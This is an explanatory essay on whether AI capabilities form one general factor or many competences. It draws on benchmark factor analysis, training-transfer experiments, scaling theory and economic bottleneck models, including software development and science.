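Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared how well six possible structures of AI capabilities fitted the answers of more than 4,000 open models to individual questions. They then measured how well each structure separated right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95, and a general factor alone scored 0.90. But six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also scored 0.95.

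The unrelated factors cannot explain why the benchmarks correlate, and they fitted the overall pattern of correlations worse. But for predicting a model's answers on a benchmark, the general factor adds very little to knowing how good the model is at that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also found that as models grow, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

### What a large first factor can hide

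If you scored every popular car of the past century on braking, heating, fuel use and sound, the scores would correlate strongly, and factor analysis would find a large factor for general quality. But working on a car's radio doesn't improve its brakes. The scores rose together because manufacturers worked on all of these features, and later cars benefited from all that work.

Some of the correlation between AI models' benchmark scores may reflect when the models were released. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share of the variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that 14.9-point drop is very wide, from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

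In the invented table, release date completely explains the averages, because they rise by exactly 20 points a year. Once the effect of date is removed, the largest factor is the contrast between academic and practical tests, which accounts for 83% of the remaining variation. The models did improve, but their improvement over time can't show whether their developers did one thing or four separate things.

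Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own data, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Model size can have a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an earlier leaderboard mostly reflected the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between the tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial, so neither age nor size explains the whole pattern.

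In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between people's scores on mental tests to a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916, much as Hanson later did, that scores would also correlate if the tests drew on many of the same independent abilities. This objection would apply to AI models even if they were all the same size and came out on the same day.

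The mathematics shows why factor analysis cannot settle the dispute. Suppose the mind has many independent parts of equal weight. One test uses a fraction p of them and another a fraction q, both chosen at random. The expected correlation between the tests is:

√p × √q

If three tests use 81%, 64% and 49% of the parts, their correlations are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A completely different mind, with only one general ability on which the tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, would produce the same correlations, because with a single factor the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

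Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, trace the modern debate about general intelligence back to Spearman and Thomson, and suggest that AI researchers avoid taking sides. Someone who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can score it on a range of sports without assuming that it has some level of "athletic intelligence". This is sensible advice for choosing a robot, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know whether practising handball will also make the robot better at polo.

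Factor analysis also misses any ability that every model lacks or that no benchmark measures, and this limitation matters more for the economic question. Suppose the invented table had a fifth test, learning a new job over a month, on which all four models scored zero. Those scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with anything. The first dimension would still account for 94% of the variation, even if the missing ability were worth more to employers than the other four together. If continual learning is the decisive missing capability, as Patel believes, the data would look roughly like this.

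Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, give an example of abilities that the usual tests miss. They found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, then tried tests that neuropsychologists use on people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. The player could see a record of all past moves, so the test required very little memory. Eleven people scored 0.98 out of 1. When the boxes appeared only as a picture, several models scored close to zero on the harder version. Adding a text description that contained no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. The models were mostly from 2025, and their results on the new tests correlated with their standard benchmark scores, so the new tests measure something only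 partly separate.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

Researchers can test whether abilities share a cause by training a model on one subject and measuring how much the training transfers to others. In a 2025 conversation, Barnett called the amount of transfer "a large crux". If transfer is strong, recordings of a limited range of work might be enough to teach agency to a model that already knows a lot about the world. If it is weak, developers need data on nearly everything they want a model to do.

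Barnett was impressed that language models could follow long conversations on subjects that their training text probably hadn't covered in the same way. Erdil thought transfer from reasoning training was narrower. He described models that could solve hard problems by combining obscure facts but treated a game as broken when something unexpected happened in it.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that had become good at mathematics and found that, for most, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. In a controlled experiment, they then took two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a mid-sized model that had received only its initial training on text, and trained both only on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by trial and error, with a reward for each right answer, and the other learned to imitate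 a larger model's worked solutions.

| Test | Before | After trial and error | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
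| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

The two copies ended up almost equally good at competition mathematics, but the one trained by imitation became much worse at following instructions and at conversation. The one trained by trial and error improved on every test in the table, though only slightly on medical questions and following instructions. So whether mathematical skill transfers depends heavily on how a model acquires it, which makes it hard to count abilities by transfer alone.

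The large gain in planning scores probably overstates how much the model's planning improved. A model fresh from its initial training has had little practice answering questions in the form a test requires. Both copies gained more than 50 points, even though the methods had opposite effects elsewhere, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer in that form.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used trial and error to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model of similar size from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming but not at every other task. If mathematics training had strengthened a single general ability in both models, both should have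 improved on the other tasks too.

Their explanation is that such training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. In a simplified version of their model with one training problem, the effect on a new problem is:

new weight of a strategy = old probability × (change on the training problem)^c

Here c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose a model tackles a puzzle by algebra half the time and by checking every case the other half. Training on a similar mathematics problem raises its use of algebra there from 40% to 80% and lowers its use of checking from 60% to 20%. If c is 1, the weights on the puzzle change by the same factors, to 0.5 × 2 = 1 for algebra and 0.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.17 for checking, so the model now uses algebra 86% of the time. This helps if algebra solves the puzzle, but if the solution requires checking every case, the model's chance of choosing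 the right approach has fallen from 50% to 14%.

The model's written solutions are consistent with this. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts per question each time. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the later attempts used an approach that appeared in none of the 16 earlier attempts at the same question. Training may have made rare approaches common, or taught the model a few new ones.

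If this account is right, it also explains why researchers have found different answers about whether mathematics training helps with programming. Huan and colleagues found that mathematics training by trial and error raised programming scores by 11 points. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) also reports that training in either subject improved the other. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that mathematics training only marginally improved programming and science, and that larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made programming worse. These experiments used different models and problems, so their results can all be correct.

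Improvements can also transfer mainly in one direction. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models given further training in mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on programming, but lost 0.27% on tasks that depend on specialised knowledge. By contrast, models given further training in knowledge-heavy subjects gained 21.40% on mathematics and 12.16% on programming. These results give less reason to expect progress in mathematics to spread to office work, a lot of which depends on specialised knowledge.

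Whether a model's capabilities improve together seems to depend largely on what it learned from its initial training on text. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, programming and science all benefited from reinforcement learning in other subjects, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly when the model was trained on them directly. The paper suggests this is because the initial text contained plenty of mathematics, programming and science, so reinforcement learning in almost any subject could bring out what the model already knew. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* likewise found that reinforcement learning improved reasoning without adding fundamentally new knowledge.

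*Reasoning Gym* (2025) reports that a small model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a set of cognitive puzzles. It remained poor at the games, so the gains can't have come from mastering them. Perhaps the training taught it a more careful way of working that helped more with algebra than with the games.

Agency is the candidate that matters most to Erdil and Barnett, but there is less evidence about it. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, a study from March 2026, trained agents in one simulated environment at a time and tested them in others. Training improved performance in the other environments in most cases and reduced it in a few, but agents still did much better in the environments where they had trained.

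*Rufus-Air* (2026) used a wider range of training tasks. Its developers started from 1,000 artificial environments, each with its own database and about 35 tools, and kept roughly 2,000 tasks. In one, the agent had to build a playlist of an artist's most popular songs. After this training, the model gained 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, a general test of tool use, and 9.8 points on a simulated retail service desk. Its scores on mathematics, science and programming held steady or rose slightly. So at least some of what makes an agent useful carries over from tasks like building playlists to retail service, though both involve calling tools and changing records.

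This evidence does not settle how much transfer the leading AI companies get. Most of the experiments used small or mid-sized models and trained them on a narrow range of problems. The leading companies train far larger models on many kinds of task at once, and they publish little about which tasks improved which abilities.

### Smooth progress from separate skills

The prediction error of language models falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed how this smooth curve could come from thousands of separate skills, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks, rather than from growth in a single underlying quantity.

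Some skills help to predict a great deal of text, such as knowing that a closing bracket follows an opening one. Others help only rarely. In the model, a network learns the most frequently useful skills first, because they reduce its error most. Number the skills from the most to the least used, and suppose the frequency of skill k is proportional to:

1 / k^(1+α)

A network that has learned the first n skills still makes errors wherever it needs one of the rest. Adding up the frequencies of all the remaining skills gives an error that is roughly proportional to:

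1 / n^α

This is a power law, which real networks also follow. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out the derivation and its link to size. If each skill needs as many parameters in a large network as in a small one, a network ten times as large can learn ten times as many skills. This reduces the avoidable error by about 90% when α is 1, but by only about 20% when α is 0.1, which is closer to real language models.

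Models acquire each skill suddenly, but their average error falls smoothly because they acquire different skills at different times and each reduces the error only slightly. A task that requires one or more particular skills can therefore go from impossible to easy while the average error hardly changes.

Under this model, the many-competences view is compatible with an almost perfect general factor. If all networks learn the skills in the same order, each network has all the skills of the weaker ones plus some more, so the number of skills it has learned, n, describes it completely. Benchmark scores would then fit a single scale like the one Ho and colleagues built, even if intelligence consisted of thousands of parts.

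The evidence for the model is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on artificial data. They also sorted a language model's predictions into apparent skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the expected pattern. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the benefit of larger networks but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training, and proposes a "domino" model as an alternative.

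Frequency may not be the only factor in the order in which models learn abilities. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews other explanations, including evidence that models learn the components of a task before the whole. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually learned useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the task. An ability can therefore be developing before test scores improve.

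If frequency does matter, models learn last the skills that rarely come up in their training text, however valuable those skills are to employers. People write much more about algebra than about how they realised that a delivery had gone to the wrong address. This is another possible reason, independent of evolution, for the gap between what models know and what they can do at work. Developers can get round the problem with trial-and-error training, in which a model can practise a rare skill as often as they like, but they have to know that the skill is missing and find a way to reward it.

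### Why the scores rise together

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated but rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work to improve each ability separately.

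The training experiments count against both extremes. Mathematics practice pushed Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions on the same tasks, which should not have happened if the link between capabilities were entirely deep. If the link were entirely contingent, practice at making playlists should not have helped with retail service-desk tasks. A mixture fits better. Initial training on text gives models very many partly developed skills, in much the same order from one model to the next. Further training brings out skills close to those practised and sometimes suppresses others. Developers then find the skills that lag and train on those. Together, these processes would produce a large general factor, along with some specialisation by company.

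On this reading, scores will keep rising together as long as developers keep paying for data and computation in many areas at once. If the link between capabilities is closer to contingent, Epoch AI expects broad progress to continue, but with little improvement in areas that developers don't specifically invest in. It quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", which means covering them in training. The companies' heavy spending on practice environments for particular industries suggests that they don't expect general ability to be enough, though training in these environments might also improve performance elsewhere.

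A forecaster can therefore use the general factor to predict that next year's models will do better on tests similar to today's. It is much less useful for predicting an ability that nobody has trained or measured. The factor also isn't evidence that models lack only a few capabilities rather than many, since thousands of separate skills could produce it.

If training on a few thousand varied tasks improves agents in settings they have never seen, developers may be able to supply many agentic skills together, as Barnett hopes, and a long list of missing capabilities could shrink faster. The gains so far are several points on related tests, well short of competence at a whole job. There is hardly any evidence either way for continual learning, because transfer experiments almost always test a model after it has stopped learning.

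Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that tests something unusual that models weren't trained on, and checking whether scores on it still correlate with the general factor. If they did, that would be good evidence for a deeper common ability. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the companies' training data.

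## How one missing competence limits what the others are worth

A competence's value to an employer depends partly on which others come with it. A system that writes good code is worth little to a company until somebody can check the code. Economists call such inputs complements because each is worth more when the others are present, so a missing one limits what the rest are worth. The bottleneck is the input whose shortage currently limits output.

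Economists disagree about how much one missing competence limits the value of the others. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' large ones to this disagreement. In the simplest economic model, the only loss from a missing competence is the savings on the tasks that require it, but in stricter models it can make all the other competences nearly worthless.

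### Adding up the savings

When AI makes part of the economy's work cheaper, total productivity rises by roughly:

gain = share of the economy affected × saving

If AI cuts the cost of producing 5% of output by 30%, the gain is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. This one-time gain is spread over the years firms take to adopt the technology.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used a version of this formula to forecast the effect of AI over ten years, and so did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Acemoglu's answer was 0.66% and theirs was 6.8%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out what each put into the formula:

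| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Product of the four | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The first two inputs give the share of the economy affected, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. The last two give the saving, which is about 14% and 23% respectively. These forecasts assume that AI saves only labour, which accounts for a little over half of the value. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but multiplying them produces a tenfold difference in the result, most of which comes from the share affected.

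Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors used a similar method in 2026 for the six years to 2030. Their three scenarios give total gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. In the scenario with the highest gain, AI affects half of all tasks and firms use it in 60% of the cases where they could.

Acemoglu's 20% figure for the share affected is partly a judgement about what AI can do. If continual learning let AI take on work that people now learn on the job, he would have to raise that figure, and his formula would give a larger gain. A low forecast of this kind therefore mostly reflects what the forecaster already believed about AI's competences, and is not evidence that AI lacks many of them.

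The formula also treats tasks as separate, so it gives a travel agency the same savings from automating bookings whether or not AI can also deal with a stranded customer. This approximation is reasonable when savings are small but becomes less reliable as AI takes over more of a job.

### When a job needs every task

Suppose a worker writes one report a day, each report requires ten tasks, and the tasks take equal time. If AI takes over five of them at no cost, the worker can spend the whole day on the other five and finish two reports. More generally, if AI takes over k of N equal tasks, output per worker rises by a factor of at most:

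N / (N − k)

Economists say that tasks are used in fixed proportions when extra work on one can't make up for leaving out another. If a worker divides their time equally among ten such tasks, automating one and spreading the freed time over the rest raises output by only 11%. Automating eight makes output five times as large, and automating nine makes it ten times as large. The ninth task therefore adds more than the first eight together. Once all ten are automated, the worker's time no longer limits output.

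These are upper limits because AI costs money, somebody may have to check its work, and the worker may not be able to move to the remaining tasks. If only a specialist who is already fully booked can do those tasks, automating the first five adds nothing until the firm trains or hires another.

The economist William Baumol applied the same reasoning to whole industries in the 1960s. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates it with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double. If each industry starts with half the labour and the two goods are produced in fixed proportions, the labour needed for one think-piece and one building falls from 2 units to 1.01, so output rises 1.98-fold and nearly everybody ends up working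 in construction.

This model is compatible with both views of AI, because N is the number of tasks, not competences. If AI lacks one competence and three of the ten tasks require it, output can still rise more than threefold. If all ten require it, AI takes over none of them, however good it is at everything else. So the few-capabilities view is right that one missing competence can hold back most of the value, provided nearly every task depends on it. That is plausibly true of noticing one's own mistakes, but not of drawing up a new mathematical definition.

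### Ten steps that must all succeed

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model in which every step of production must succeed or the product is worthless. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If the steps fail independently, the chance that the whole job succeeds is the product of their separate chances:

0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

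0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A system that gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time completes the job only about a third of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job nine times in ten.

Improving one step of a job is worth more when the other steps are already reliable. In a ten-step job, if the other nine steps each succeed 90% of the time, raising one step from 90% to 99% adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance of success, but it adds 8.2 points if the other nine are at 99%. If nine steps are at 99.9% and the tenth is at 50%, the job succeeds about half the time, and an employer would pay well for a person who could do just that tenth step reliably.

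The same arithmetic applies to competences. Suppose each task requires ten competences, drawn at random from a large number. An AI system that has 90% of all competences can do about 35% of tasks, and one that has 99% can do about 90%. Under fixed proportions, output per worker would be about 1.5 times the original level in the first case and 10 times in the second. Most of the economic effect would arrive with the last few competences, so Barnett's late and fairly sudden effect could occur even if intelligence had a great many parts.

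One competence, the ability to notice a failed step and try again, could also improve every step at once. If a system that gets each step right 90% of the time caught every failure, and its second attempt was as reliable as its first, it would reach 99% on each step and complete a ten-step job 90% of the time instead of 35%. In practice, the second attempt may well repeat the first mistake. But this is probably the best economic argument that agency, or some part of it, is worth more than the competences AI already has.

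Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker who has to divide a fixed amount of time between steps. Suppose there are two steps, and the quality of each equals the fraction of the day the worker spends on it. If the worker splits the day evenly, output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one step at a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend the whole day on the other, and output rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, even though the machine does its step worse than the worker did.

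The value of automating one task is hard to judge in isolation, because it depends on which other tasks are automated. Gans and Goldfarb show that a firm may need to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be profitable, even if the machines improve smoothly. They also find that workers can earn more when AI takes over part of their job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Measures of AI exposure that average over tasks will therefore exaggerate how many workers AI displaces.

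### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how readily producers and customers can use more of one thing in place of another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two quantities when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the two are used in fixed proportions whatever their prices. At one, the share of spending on each stays the same when prices change. Above one, a larger share goes to whatever becomes cheaper.

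Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*., combine the outputs of N tasks, Y₁ to Y_N, with this formula:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + Y_N^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below one, total output cannot exceed the output of the one task in limited supply, even when the supply of every other task is unlimited. Economists call that task a weak link.

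Suppose AI makes some of the economy's work 100 times cheaper, and people can move freely to the rest. The formula then gives the following output, as a multiple of the original level:

| Elasticity | 5% of the work | 50% of the work | 95% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 2.0 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 2.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 10 | 79 |
| 2 | 5.95 | 50.5 | 95 |

The simple savings formula gives 0.05 × 0.99, or about 5%, for the first column. This is nearly right when the elasticity is low but far too small when it is 2, because people then switch to whatever AI has made cheap. Someone who thinks cheap software can replace much of what people now buy will therefore expect an enormous effect from AI that can only write software, while someone who doesn't will expect a few per cent.

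The O-ring model doesn't fit neatly on this scale. Excellent work on other steps cannot make up for one very bad step, because no step can be more than 100% reliable. Yet the model multiplies the steps together, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one, and that value would normally suggest that strong steps can compensate fairly well for weak ones.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. Studies of how easily firms replace labour with machines and other capital mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that between labour and capital. The history of computing also suggests an elasticity below one. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to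 3.0%. If the elasticity were above one, the share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

They also estimate what would have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them any new tasks. About 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They had to use ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when, so the exact figure deserves little trust. Still, the result fits Erdil's view that most of AI's future value lies in tasks it cannot yet do, and that making a good theorem-prover even better would add much less.

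In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that computers can invert a matrix, a standard calculation, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth cannot accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

The evidence for a low elasticity of substitution is good for past machines, which could do only a narrow range of things, but it is less clear whether it applies to AI. The elasticity could also be very different between writing and reviewing code than between software and housing, and a single number for the whole economy would not show the difference.

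### Whether AI should be evenly capable

If one missing competence limits the value of the rest, it seems developers should work on the weakest one. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) find that whether this would be good for workers depends on whether people and AI can combine partial solutions.

In their model, each problem has a difficulty in two areas, and solving it takes knowledge that at least matches the difficulty in both. Suppose the areas are engineering and dealing with clients, and difficulties are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An AI system with knowledge of 0.9 in engineering and 0.3 in dealing with clients solves 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of problems alone. A person with knowledge of 0.5 and 0.8 solves 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% alone.

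If a person and an AI system can combine partial solutions, the system does the engineering, the person deals with the client, and together they solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of problems. If one of them has to solve the whole problem, they solve only 52%, which is the person's 40% plus the system's 27%, minus the 15% that both could solve alone. The difference is the 20% of problems that go unsolved even though the two have the necessary knowledge between them.

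When partial solutions combine, workers are best off with a deliberately uneven AI, as long as they are strong enough in their own area, because any improvement where AI is weak lets it solve problems that a person could have helped with. When partial solutions do not combine, improving AI in its weak area can raise wages if AI is far enough ahead of people in its strong area. Many of the problems AI can then solve were beyond the person anyway, so the person no longer wastes time on them.

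Ide and Talamàs focus on pay, and what is best for workers doesn't necessarily maximise output. But whether partial solutions can be combined matters for output too, because it determines whether a firm can hire someone to supply only the missing competence.

### More code, slightly more software

Programming is the best place to look for these effects, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main code-sharing website. It compared each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

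They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. Developers who used all three produced the following, relative to developers without them:

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
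| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, was up to 180% higher, but software releases were only 30% higher. Even the increase in releases may overstate the benefit. More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The additional apps may have been poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

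The economists estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. When the later effort stays fixed, unlimited output from the earlier stage multiplies the result by:

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here θ measures how strongly the result depends on the earlier stage. If the result depends equally on both stages, θ is 0.5, and an unlimited supply of code raises output by only 26%.

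Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so some of the measured difference may be due to differences between early adopters and other developers. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. But these problems would have to affect commits and releases very differently to explain why commits rose six times as much as releases. A simpler objection is that releases were never likely to rise in proportion to code, since developers can put the extra work into making each release better. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

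### Working around the missing step

The 26% gain holds only if people keep putting the same effort into each stage. If AI writes all the code, the people who used to write it can review and test instead. In the example with equal stages and an elasticity of 0.25, moving everyone to the remaining stage doubles the effort there and raises output to 2.5 times its original level instead of 1.26 times.

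The main counterargument to pessimism about bottlenecks is that firms can change how they work. They can move people to the scarce step, redesign the product so that it needs less of that step, or accept a cheaper substitute. The scarcer the step becomes, the more a firm can gain from these changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that assigned more people to code review, the scarce step, and also turned to a cheaper substitute. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months of the study, average monthly pull requests per person rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI, but cannot tell how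 much of the rest was also due to it.

The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company responded mostly by having software do the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews became a formality, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

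Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project. This should not have been possible if human review had been a true weak link. Either the software had become good enough to replace the reviewers, or much of the reviewing had never been very necessary.

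A third possibility is that the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues could not measure security incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain, and the company was an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending for AI tools. Adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by 44% in the company's newer code, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in its older code, where mistakes are presumably easier to make and harder to spot.

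Other developers are making similar changes. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 14% had AI agents assign reviews to other agents. Interviews suggested that developers adopted these tools partly because the volume of code was growing, so a bottleneck created by one use of AI led them to use AI for review as well.

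A firm that reorganises its work still needs a competence unless it can find a substitute or do without it. But the possibility of reorganising weakens any argument that infers a limit on output directly from a list of things AI cannot do, because today's jobs contain many steps that suit human workers, and no one knows which of them a firm would keep if it designed the work around AI.

### More hypotheses than experiments

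In science, the need for experiments is a bottleneck that is much harder to work around. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts how, in 2024, the microbiologist José Penadés gave the company's AI system Co-Scientist a problem about superbugs that his team had solved but not yet published. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations, and the first was the one his team had spent most of a decade establishing. He thought that having it at the start would have saved years. But another laboratory given the same list would still have needed experiments to learn that the first explanation was right.

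*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the previous two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

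Checking AI output also takes up part of the time saved. Hall reports that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. This figure is based on the scientists' own impressions, and the online panels used to recruit them may have attracted frequent AI users. A longer list of untested ideas is also not necessarily bad if the top ideas are better than before.

How much AI can speed up a field depends on how much of its work is physical. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines data on 207,000 research sessions with an economic model. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI, and would rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every non-physical step. The report presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions,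 not as forecasts. If the steps of research must be done in fixed proportions, a 16-fold rise would mean that about 6% of the work remained for people.

The possible speedup is smaller in biology and chemistry because of laboratory work. If half of a biologist's time goes on experiments that AI cannot do, the same formula implies that AI can at most double the pace of the biologist's work, however good it becomes at reading, planning and analysis. Laboratories can try to automate experiments, but James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that automation so far works mostly for some chemistry experiments, is much harder with animals and can be prohibitively expensive.

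## What the small economic effect so far can show

Erdil took AI's small economic effect as a sign that many competences are still missing. That follows only if the effect is small and would probably have been larger with just one competence missing. Official statistics still showed a small effect in late 2026. The second condition is harder to establish, because one missing competence could also explain the small effect. Slow adoption, poor measurement and the short time since the strongest models came out are other possible explanations.

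### Wide but light use

In November 2026, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues reviewed the American evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found small effects of AI on overall productivity and small, somewhat mixed effects on the labour market. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June, so it describes the economy of early 2026. Despite the small effects so far, they think large and lasting effects on productivity are likely eventually.

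The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, gives further reasons for the rise in productivity that are unrelated to AI. Tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from low-productivity sectors such as farming and construction, and temporary employment has fallen sharply. Suppose ten workers each produce $100 an hour and two each produce $40. If those two leave, average output rises from $90 an hour to $100, although no worker produces more and total output has fallen.

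Estimates of the share of firms that use AI are about 20% in a Census Bureau survey and 58% to 78% in others, according to a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve paper, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* attributes such gaps mainly to differences in whom the surveys sample and what they count. It reports that in November 2025 about 41% of workers used generative AI at work, while 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. The share of workers at adopting firms can be much higher than the share of firms that adopt. If one firm with 91 employees adopts AI and nine firms with one employee each do not, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of workers are at a firm that has.

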